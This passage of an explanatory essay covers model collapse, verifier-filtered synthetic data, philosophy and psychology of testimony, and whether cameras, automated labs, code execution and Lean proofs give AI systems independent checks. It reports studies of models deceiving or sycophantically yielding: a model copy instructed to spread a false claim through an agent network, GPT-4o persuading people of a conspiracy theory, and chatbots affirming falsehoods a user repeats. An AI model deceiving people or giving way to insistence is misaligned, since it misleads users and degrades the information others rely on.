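With *M* = 100 and *n* = 100, about 37 per cent of the variance remains. If the original standard deviation was 10 centimetres, it would fall to about 6 centimetres. The proportion of people more than 20 centimetres from the average would fall from about 4.6 per cent to 0.1 per cent, assuming the average did not change. With a million heights per generation, 99.99 per cent of the variance would remain. A very large corpus therefore protects common patterns well, but it protects a fact much less if only a handful of its documents mention it.

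A standard correction, dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M*, keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, a quantity that falls by half and then rises by half ends at 75 per cent of where it began. The average stays constant because a few runs have very large variances, while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks towards zero.

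### Adding data instead of replacing it

In these examples, each generation's data replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, examines what happens when developers add new data to the old instead. Earlier work on linear regression had shown that test error grows in proportion to the number of generations when data is replaced. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error stays below a fairly small constant when data accumulates.

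The reason is easiest to see when each model only has to estimate an average, θ. The first batch is real, and each later batch comes from the latest model. Because a batch is finite, batch *n* misses the average it came from by a random error *e<sub>n</sub>*, with variance *v*. Under replacement, the new model inherits the old estimate and all of the new error:

$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + e_n, \qquad \text{total error variance} = nv$$

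Under accumulation, the new batch makes up only 1/*n* of the pool, so its error counts for only 1/*n* as much:

$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}, \qquad \text{total error variance} = v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v$$

After 100 generations, the total is 100*v* under replacement and about 1.6*v* under accumulation, even though real data then makes up only 1 per cent of the pool. The size of the pool accounts for much of the difference. If each model trained on an entirely synthetic set as large as the whole pool, the total would be about 5.2*v*, but it would grow without limit. Accumulation keeps old mistakes from multiplying but never removes them, and the models learn nothing about the world that wasn't in the first batch.

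Accumulating data is closer to what developers do. Old pages stay online, archives keep earlier snapshots, and people go on writing, so no developer has to train only on the previous model's output. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) summarises later research in which fresh real data stabilised training and accumulated data prevented complete collapse. But the proof assumes that every model trains on the whole pool, and developers filter and reweight their data. Dolezal and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether the damage occurs only when models learn from their own lineage or also when many different models learn from one another.

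A model can lose rare material long before it collapses completely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* therefore tries to forecast how likely a model is to lose a set fraction of its rare cases within a limited number of rounds. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little written text may suffer earlier and more severely than widely written ones.

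### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers who deliberately train on model outputs often use a verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, to decide which outputs to keep. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports experiments showing that training on outputs selected by a verifier can work substantially better than training on unverified ones, and in some settings even better than training on the full human-written dataset. This is possible because a good verifier adds information that the model didn't have. For instance, a program that runs code can reject a solution to which the model gave a high probability.

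A verifier can also introduce errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression and finds that the benefit of verification depends on the amount of synthetic data and on how strict and biased the verifier is. If a verifier wrongly put the boiling point of water at 95 °C and kept only figures close to that, each round of training would move the model towards 95 °C. A stricter verifier would make the model's answers more uniform but no more accurate. Selecting for typical, polished prose could also discard the unusual text that is already most at risk of being lost.

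Even when filtering a model's outputs before training on them helps at first, it may not keep working. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained over several rounds on their own outputs, which a second model had scored and filtered. Performance improved and then declined when every round used the same amount of data. It generally kept improving if the amount increased each round, although some models got worse after very extensive fine-tuning.

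A verifier can prevent collapse, but only if it is reliable about the subject. Verifiers can realistically be that reliable for code and much of mathematics. But for a fact like a stranger's birthday, a verifier trained on the same web pages as the model may accept the model's mistake. Filtering the text also won't catch traits that pass between related models through harmless-looking data.

### When an error gains a second source

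Model collapse mostly makes rare content rarer, but a rare falsehood can become common when websites publish and copy it. Suppose a model invents a birthday, a website prints it, and two other sites copy it. If only one page gives the correct date, a later model that matches the frequencies in its training data will give the wrong date a probability of 75 per cent. The three pages repeat one guess, so the copies add no evidence, but predicting each of them still lowers the pretraining loss.

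Keeping the original data doesn't prevent this, because the false pages still outnumber the correct one. The proof for accumulated data assumes that errors are random and independent, so that they partly cancel out, but copies of one error don't cancel. Facts that appear only once or twice are most at risk, since models often get them wrong to begin with and repeated resampling loses them first.

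The best-known case began as a test. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. According to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026), major AI systems were describing the condition as real within weeks, and peer-reviewed literature then cited the fake studies. Those citations give readers, and models trained on them, what looks like a second source.

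This case shows only part of the cycle in which models learn from earlier models' errors. A person invented the condition, and the chatbots may have found the papers through search. It is also unclear whether the researchers who cited the papers got them from a chatbot. Careless citation is much older than language models. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20 per cent of people who cite a paper have read it, while the rest probably copy the reference from someone else. A reference that a model invents can spread in the same way once one published paper includes it.

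The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen when software digitised a paper from the 1950s and joined words from two neighbouring columns. It later appeared in published research and in the output of language models. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, points out that developers could filter out every page containing the phrase, but they would also lose the pages that explain why it is wrong.

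## How do people cope with false perception and false testimony?

The researchers who cited the fake papers on bixonimania could have read them first. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who invented the condition, told SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe, that her test had exposed a weakness in humans as well as in AI. People accept most of what they believe on someone else's word, and some of it is false. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when it is reasonable to take another person's word, and psychologists have measured how well people judge when to do so.

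### Hume, Reid and default trust

David Hume wrote in *An enquiry concerning human understanding*, "It is experience only, which gives authority to human testimony." He thought we come to trust what people tell us because, over the years, we find that it usually matches what we then see. Where experience is mixed, he subtracts the weaker side from the stronger, so a hundred cases against fifty leave us in doubt, while a hundred against one leave us fairly sure. He also lists reasons to trust a witness less, such as a doubtful character or something to gain.

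Hume gives the example of an Indian prince from a hot country who refused to believe the first travellers who told him about frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, because he had never seen anything like water turning solid and so needed very strong testimony to believe it. But the travellers were right. The prince had seen plenty of water, but all of it was warm, so his own observations misled him.

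Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that we may believe what people tell us without first checking their record. He thought that people naturally have two matching dispositions, to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. His best argument was that children believe nearly everything, and experience makes them more careful. If trust came from experience, they would start out sceptical and grow more trusting as the evidence came in.

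Philosophers call Hume's view reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. They call Reid's view anti-reductionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, anti-reductionists accuse their opponents of individualism, the view that only people who evaluate testimony for themselves can gain knowledge from it. Most philosophers on both sides agree that people can learn from testimony (Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*), but they disagree about how and when.

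Tyler Burge defended a version of Reid's view in *Content Preservation* (1993). He held that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources generally aim at the truth. When Burge wrote this, nearly all fluent prose came from people. A language model's output is just as intelligible, but it is much less clear that its source aims at the truth.

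Elizabeth Fricker replied in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that default trust gives people permission to be gullible. She thought that an adult should monitor each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, though she accepted that children begin by simply believing, and she didn't ask hearers to justify testimony in general. Monitoring sounds sensible, but people are poor at spotting insincerity. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many lie-detection experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Monitoring probably works better for competence, or when the hearer already knows something about the speaker or the subject.

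Jennifer Lackey argued in *Learning from Words* (2008) that both sides had left something out. In one of her cases, a teacher who privately believes in creationism teaches her pupils evolution accurately. The pupils learn something true that she doesn't believe, so Lackey concluded that learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable. On this view, one could argue, without deciding whether a language model has beliefs, that people can learn from it.

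Lackey also thinks that the hearer needs a positive reason for trust. She imagines someone who finds a book, apparently a diary in English, that an alien has dropped. He doesn't know whether aliens tend to tell the truth, or whether the book is a diary or fiction. Lackey thinks he would be irrational to believe it, even if every word is accurate. Hybrid views like hers are popular, but Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that they still have some of the problems they were meant to avoid.

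Like the finder of the diary, a text-only model has no experience outside the text with which to judge the writers. It has far more text than one diary, but that wouldn't help if all the writers followed the same false story.

### Has anyone checked enough?

Tony Coady's *Testimony* (1992) contains the best-known objection to Hume, and it suggests that people differ less from AI systems than we tend to think. Hume said that we observe how well reports fit the facts. If "we" means humanity, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about other people's observations only through their testimony. If it means each person alone, Coady thought the claim was plainly false. Most people have never examined the circulation of the blood or surveyed a coastline, and they have done far less fieldwork than Hume's argument requires.

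A reductionist can answer that nobody has to check every report, in the same way that a factory doesn't test every light bulb. If someone checks *n* randomly chosen reports and all of them are right, the largest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this (at the usual 5 per cent level) is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A person who has checked 300 reports and found them all true can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such reports are false. People make that many checks in everyday life by following directions, looking for the milk where someone said it was, and catching trains at the advertised time.

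The sample isn't random, because people check the reports that are easy to check, such as those about milk and trains. Those checks don't show whether people are equally reliable about the Battle of Hastings or the mass of the electron. Someone who believes that historians are more careful than gossips probably learned that from other people too. Sampling therefore supports only part of Hume's view, since people have good first-hand evidence about the reliability of everyday testimony and rather little about the rest.

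Coady's objection therefore narrows the difference between people and models, since a person who believes that the electron has a certain mass relies on text much as a model does. But having a few hundred checks is very different from having none. Suppose every temperature in a handbook is ten degrees too low. Someone who boils a kettle and reads 100 °C has reason to doubt the entry for water and, because the errors follow one rule, the other entries too. A coherent error can be the easiest kind to expose with an outside check, even when it can't be detected from the text alone.

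Even this check depends on testimony, because somebody else made the thermometer. Makers have traditionally used boiling water as one of the fixed points for marking the scale. If the maker had taken 90 from the same handbook, the thermometer's reading would have matched the handbook and wouldn't have been an independent check.

### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose a driver hears that the bridge ahead has closed. Before hearing anything, she would have put the chance at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each of three neighbours would say that the bridge had closed 80 per cent of the time if it had, and 20 per cent of the time if it hadn't. A report of closure is therefore four times likelier if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

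$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{64}{9}, \qquad P = \frac{64}{64 + 9} \approx 88\%$$

Now suppose that only the first neighbour went to look, and the other two repeat whatever he said. They would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, so their reports multiply the odds by one:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 1 \times 1 = \frac{4}{9}, \qquad P = \frac{4}{4 + 9} \approx 31\%$$

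Real reports often fall in between. If the second and third neighbours each repeat the first neighbour half the time and otherwise look for themselves, each agrees with a report of closure 90 per cent of the time if the bridge has closed and 60 per cent if it hasn't. Each agreement then multiplies the odds of closure by only 1.5, which brings them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman argued that a layperson can't always decide between experts by counting how many take each side. If a guru's followers would believe whatever he told them, true or false, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, even if there are thousands of them. A follower's agreement counts as evidence only if she is at least somewhat more likely to accept his true claims than his false ones.

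Goldman also looked for ways laypeople could judge experts without understanding the subject, such as checking their track records. Few people can follow the calculations behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. This partly answers Coady, because it lets people check first-hand a subject that most of them otherwise know only from testimony.

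People often fail to consider whether sources are independent. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif and colleagues had people read several articles that made the same economic prediction. The readers were about as convinced when all the articles relied on a single source as when each relied on a different one.

Groups of language models can make a similar mistake. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed six copies of a model in a small network where they could exchange messages, keep memories, and search and publish on a simulated web. One copy had instructions to promote a false claim about something invented, and the other five had to judge it. Models that were simply asked about such claims accepted 0 to 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds of discussion, 33.7 to 96.0 per cent of the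 honest copies accepted them, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. The average was 35.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 50.4 per cent for GPT-5.5.

In tests with two smaller models, Yu and colleagues removed the promoter halfway through, and acceptance of the claim changed by less than one percentage point. By then the promoter's articles were on the simulated web and the honest copies had the claim in their memories.

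The models' errors were partly understandable, because the background pages never mentioned the invented things, so the honest copies found support for the claim and nothing against it. A person might also come to believe in a new product that way. But four Qwen models also accepted, on average, 82.4 per cent of the claims that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible.

### Whom children believe

Reid was partly right about children. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris tested 119 children in three experiments. In the first, the children watched one speaker name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, such as by calling a ball a shoe. The two speakers then gave conflicting names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate speaker and to accept her answer, but three-year-olds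 didn't reliably do so. Both age groups trusted a speaker who had shown knowledge over one who had admitted ignorance.

Harris, Koenig and others later varied how often the speakers were wrong. Four-year-olds favoured the more accurate speaker even when she was right 75 per cent of the time and the other speaker was right 25 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds favoured her only if she had made no mistakes. Young children therefore learn whom to trust, much as Hume said adults do, but they take time to learn to allow for occasional errors.

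Young children also seem to trust speech especially. In a 2010 study by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, an adult repeatedly misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. Children who saw her mark the wrong place with an arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard her name the wrong place kept believing her. This fits Reid's idea that people start out disposed to believe what others tell them and only later learn to restrain that tendency.

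The children in Koenig and Harris's experiment could judge the speakers because they could see the ball. Models can also learn during training to favour a reliable source, but a text-only model has to judge each source by how well it agrees with other text.

When models debate a question, the most accurate one isn't necessarily the most influential. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models examined pictures of leaves and then debated their diagnoses. Grok-4.20 changed its diagnosis in only 1.3 per cent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet its reasoning changed Qwen-VL's diagnosis 324 times. Confident people also persuade others when they are wrong. The result shows that debate between models is a poor substitute for knowing which of them has been right before.

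### Repetition and correction

Repetition can mislead adults even about facts they know. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues had students read statements, some of them false, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. The students later rated the truth of these and some new statements on a six-point scale. They rated statements as truer if they had read them before. This illusory truth effect appeared even for falsehoods that contradicted facts the same students got right in a later test. Fazio and colleagues think that repeated statements are easier to process, and that people often take this ease as a sign of truth without searching their memory.

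General warnings don't seem to help much. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found an effect of 0.34 standard deviations when researchers warned people, before they read the statements, that some might be false, and 0.44 when they didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Cues about whether particular statements were true or false, such as a fact-checker's label, did change the effect.

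Repetition can be a reasonable guide to truth when people make different mistakes. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* also notes that people rely on repetition most when they have no relevant knowledge or can't easily recall it. Relying on repetition becomes harmful when someone deliberately repeats a single falsehood.

A falsehood often still influences people after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one explained that the cupboard had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain, for instance, why there had been so much smoke. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation for the fire, presumably because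 the story otherwise lacked a cause.

This continued influence is usually small. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections didn't quite undo the effect of misinformation, leaving a correlation of about 0.05. But a thorough correction can work very well. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o persuaded some participants to believe a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told these participants that the model had deceived them, and the model corrected each false claim in a second conversation, which reversed the change in their beliefs.

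Corrections followed a similar pattern in the networks Yu and colleagues studied. Reminding the honest copies to think independently reduced acceptance only from 84.4 to 79.7 per cent. Adding articles that refuted the particular claim reduced it to 57.1 per cent, and sending a correction to every copy reduced it to 27.8 per cent. For both people and models, saying exactly what is wrong seems to help more than advising general caution.

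In training, however, even explicitly labelling a claim as false may have little effect. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) reports that researchers fine-tuned models on documents that made false claims and also warned that the claims were entirely false. The models still treated the claims as true 88.6 per cent of the time on average. The article contrasts them with an eight-year-old, who would probably forget about a lie if you immediately explained that you were joking. The effect is also larger than the ordinary continued influence of falsehoods on people, who mostly accept a correction but keep a trace of the false claim.

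### Fifty repetitions in one conversation

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how models respond to repetition within a conversation. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and put each one to seven models 50 times in a row. The models took the whole conversation so far into account in each reply. Annotators who didn't know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed the falsehood (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*).

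GPT-3.5, the oldest of the models, affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. It affirmed falsehoods in 12.3 per cent of all its replies, compared with 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other five models were between these two. Sometimes a model switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation.

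Obscure statements made up 18 per cent of the set but 23.4 per cent of the affirmations, so models affirmed them about 1.4 times as often as the others. In the university's announcement, *Study*, Kelley infers from this that more training data on a topic makes a model more resistant. That is plausible, and it resembles the finding that people rely on repetition where they lack knowledge. But the researchers measured obscurity by counting Google results, which is only a rough guide to what was in the training data.

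A second experiment replaced plain repetition with 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults. Most models affirmed fewer falsehoods, and GPT-3.5's rate fell to 2.6 per cent, according to Inc. Russia. This may be because the false statement itself came up only occasionally in these conversations. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1 per cent to 22.2 per cent, but it often replied with sarcasm, and ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) notes that the annotators agreed least about this model.

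Finally, the researchers showed each model its own false replies in a fresh conversation. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected all of them, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32 per cent. Digital Trends adds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four false replies, though four is too few to conclude much from. For the models that corrected everything, the errors evidently came from the original conversation, not from what the models had learned in training.

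The experiments on people and on models differ too much to call this an illusory truth effect in machines. Fazio's students read a statement and later rated it privately, with nobody pressing them to agree. A model that faces the same claim 50 times may be giving in to the user, since post-training often rewards replies that people like. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

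Ashique KhudaBukhsh and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology had five models produce true and false claims, judge those claims, and then respond to a user who insisted on the false ones. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) reports that some models went along with claims they had themselves marked as false. Claude gave way less often than Gemini and DeepSeek.

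### What looking still adds

People also misperceive things, and their expectations shape what they see. In 1949 Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people a series of playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. People recognised normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average but needed 114 for the altered ones. At short exposures, many confidently reported altered cards as normal.

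People's expectations often come from testimony and can affect what they see. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Other scientists in France soon reported seeing the brightening too. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. The experimenters still reported the same observations. Because the scientists who had confirmed the rays shared an expectation, their reports were much weaker evidence than their number suggested.

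Wood found the error by changing something in the world and seeing whether the reports changed with it. People do this all the time on a smaller scale when they turn on a light, walk round to the other side, or pick the card up. Some illusions persist despite these checks. For example, two equal lines look unequal when their arrowheads point in different directions, and they still look unequal after a ruler shows that they are the same length.

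So perception can be fallible and still useful, but it has to respond to the facts and make its mistakes for different reasons than testimony does. The driver who has heard one report three times thinks there is a 31 per cent chance that the bridge has closed. Suppose she drives there, and is 20 times likelier to see a barrier if the bridge has closed than if it is open, and 20 times likelier to see an open road if it is open than if it has closed. Seeing a barrier raises the probability that it has closed to about 90 per cent, and seeing an open road lowers it to about 2 per cent. Hearing the same report repeated by a hundred more neighbours would have left it at 31 per cent.

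People hear and read testimony through their senses, so doubt about all perception gives them no reason to prefer testimony. This applies even to the philosophical sceptic's suggestion that all perception could be false together, as it would be for a brain in a vat.

### Where people and models differ

People begin observing the world before they can understand what others tell them. An infant learns that unsupported things fall and that hidden things usually still exist, so she can compare the first reports she understands with what she has already observed. Even people blind from birth can check reports with their other senses. A text-only model learns how objects fall and what people believe about falling objects from the same text.

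People can discount a claim later if they know who made it. If a newspaper turns out to have invented its stories, a reader can go back over what she learned from it, though imperfectly, because people often remember a claim and forget where they heard it. In pretraining, every document changes the model's parameters, and the model has no list of which claims came from where. Models can also have trouble distinguishing a claim from someone's belief in it. Newswav's *AI chatbots fail to grasp that people might believe false information* describes a study which found that chatbots missed the difference in certainty between "I know it will rain tomorrow" and "I believe it will rain tomorrow".

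People can ask questions too. The driver can ask her neighbours whether they saw the bridge themselves, to find out whether she has three separate reports or one. During pretraining, a model can't question the writer of a web page or decide to look into a claim before learning from it. A deployed system with tools can do more, but its users and developers largely decide which questions it investigates.

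People also often suffer the consequences of their errors, which helps them notice the mistakes and gives them a reason to correct them. Someone who follows a recipe and bakes a cake at 450 °F will burn it, and will probably doubt the recipe. Most people suffer no consequences for being wrong about distant wars or the age of the universe, and they may keep a false belief about such things all their lives. Training penalizes a model only where someone has built in a penalty, and pretraining penalizes it for departing from the text.

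The last difference is that people have different experiences and different friends, so one person can often catch another's mistake, though the N-rays showed that this protection is incomplete. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so if one has learned a false baking temperature, a million users can receive it on the same day. Asking a different company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

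## Do cameras, tools and search give an AI system an independent check?

A second company's model has often been trained on much of the same text as the first, whereas a camera, a proof checker or a search engine can bring in information that isn't in any model's parameters. Whether that information exposes an error depends on whether it contains the same mistakes as the training text, whether the system can choose what to examine, and whether the system acts on a result that contradicts what the model learned.

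### Learning to see from captions

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, and many of them learned what pictures show from captions. OpenAI's CLIP, an influential early example from 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP turns picture *i* into a vector *u<sub>i</sub>* and caption *j* into a vector *v<sub>j</sub>*. For each picture in a batch, training reduces

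$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i \cdot v_j / \tau)}$$

where τ is a number that sets how much small differences matter. The loss is low when the picture's vector matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. (A second term does the same for each caption.) To build a chatbot that accepts pictures, developers can feed vectors from such a network into a language model and train it further on pictures with questions and answers.

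The training loss doesn't depend on whether a caption is true. Suppose everyone on the web labelled photographs of the death cap, a deadly mushroom, as an edible species. A camera would still record the light from the mushroom correctly, but a model trained on those labels would call the mushroom edible, because its description relies on people's testimony as well as on the picture.

Some of this reliance is avoidable. Xie and Alanwar note that networks that learn from images without language now match those that learn from captions. Such a network could learn to distinguish death caps from edible mushrooms by their appearance, even if every caption confused the two. It still couldn't identify which kind is poisonous, because a photograph doesn't show that.

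### A dog with five legs

Even when the captions were right, a model may answer from patterns learned in training instead of from the picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding an extra leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked leading models of the time to count the legs or stripes. The models were right only about 17 per cent of the time on average, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers were the correct number for the unaltered picture. Telling the models to rely only on details in the picture raised their accuracy by about two percentage points.

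Those models are now old, and counting was difficult for them anyway. But poor counting alone would not explain why their wrong answers matched the expected number so often.

This kind of bias makes some reports stronger evidence than others. Suppose a model always reports four legs when a dog has four, but also reports four 60 per cent of the time when the dog has five. The model is then less than twice as likely to report four legs when the dog has four as when it has five, so that report is only weak evidence that the dog has four. A report of five legs would be strong evidence that the dog has five, because a bias toward four can't produce it.

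Xie and Alanwar measured how models weigh a picture against text that contradicts it. They compared six vision-language models with an ideal observer, a standard from research on human perception. If the two sources make independent errors with variances σ²<sub>image</sub> and σ²<sub>text</sub>, the ideal observer gives the image a weight of

$$w_{\text{image}} = \frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{image}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}$$

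Suppose a photograph of a thermometer shows 93 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a note beside it gives 100 °C with a typical error of 3 degrees. The photograph gets a weight of 0.9, and the best estimate is 93.7 °C. If the photograph is so blurred that its typical error is also 3 degrees, its weight falls to 0.5, and the estimate becomes 96.5 °C.

The models also gave more weight to the more reliable source, but they adjusted only 11 to 82 per cent as much as the ideal observer. A model at the bottom of that range would hardly change its answer when a blurred picture became clear. Many of the models' answers copied the text.

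### Robots that ignore a source they don't need

Xie and Alanwar also tested two robot policies, models that turn camera images and a typed instruction into movements. When only the instruction identified the task, one policy completed the instructed task in 97 per cent of trials. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had been enough to identify the task during training. When the researchers swapped the instructions in those scenes, the policy never completed the new task. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene performed almost the same, succeeding in 98 per cent of trials in the first kind and none in the second. A policy from another family, π<sub>0.5</sub>, followed the swapped instruction in 28 per cent of trials and completed neither task in 42 per cent.

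Here the robots followed what they saw and ignored the text. The reverse also happened when the researchers added a visual tag identifying the task to every training image. The policy never learned to use the tag, because the instruction already identified the task.

Training does little to make a model learn from a second source if the first is already enough to predict the training data. If pictures and text nearly always agree in training, a model can do well using only one of them, and its developers may not notice until the two conflict. This suggests adding a camera isn't enough to make a model check what it learned from text. The model probably also needs training examples in which the text is wrong and the picture shows the error.

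### A laboratory that tried its own recipes

An automated laboratory can do more than a camera because it can test a claim by experiment. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described A-Lab, a laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which robots mix and heat powders to make new inorganic compounds. Models trained on published recipes proposed how to make each compound, and an X-ray instrument measured the result. When a recipe worked badly, another algorithm used the measurements to choose a new one. The new recipes improved the yield for nine compounds, including six that the recipes based on the literature had not produced at all.

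A-Lab tried out what it had learned from text, measured the result and changed its approach, which a text-only model can't do. The comparison is inexact, because A-Lab's software was not a chatbot and a failed recipe isn't quite a false belief.

Szymanski and colleagues also reported that A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Other chemists disputed this in 2024, arguing that the laboratory had made no new materials and that many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The software had identified the new compounds by comparing X-ray measurements with patterns calculated from the compounds' predicted structures. The measurements came from real powders, but the software interpreted them using the predictions they were meant to test.

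### Running code and checking proofs

Some claims can be tested without senses. If a model writes a program to sort a list, a computer can run it and check whether the list comes out in order. An error in the training text can't make a wrongly ordered list pass this test.

However, running a program tests only what someone thought to test. Slocum and colleagues' models wrote smart-oven software with a false baking temperature. That software could run without errors, and even pass tests the same model wrote, and still burn the cake.

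Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, a statement and its proof. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how plausible the proof sounds or how often similar claims appear in print.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

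The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is worried about the proofs that have no Lean version, which make up more than half of the total.

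If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, barring a bug in the kernel. Readers still have to check that the proof is complete, because authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add an axiom that assumes what they needed to prove. Both problems are easy to find, since Lean flags the missing steps and can list the axioms. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for ten earlier results, which OpenAI released in August, contained no "sorry".

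It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what readers think it means. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0 if 2 and 3 are treated as natural numbers, because its standard subtraction for them stops at zero. The proof is correct, but anyone who reads the statement as ordinary subtraction will be misled.

A similar mismatch affected OpenAI's best-known result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether certain equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI claimed that they don't, and released a written proof with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that the Lean version isn't a faithful translation. For instance, the Lean code proves only a weaker version of one lemma in the written paper, so passing Lean's check doesn't guarantee that the written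 proof is correct.

The result may still be true despite the mismatch. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem could be true and the Lean proof sound, but mathematicians could spend months studying a paper whose own argument nobody has checked.

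The kernel is therefore a very good independent check on the reasoning, but not on the translation into Lean. If the same model writes both the paper and the Lean version, a misunderstanding could affect both. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that, for the ten results in August, OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. People also make mistakes in translation, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the model.

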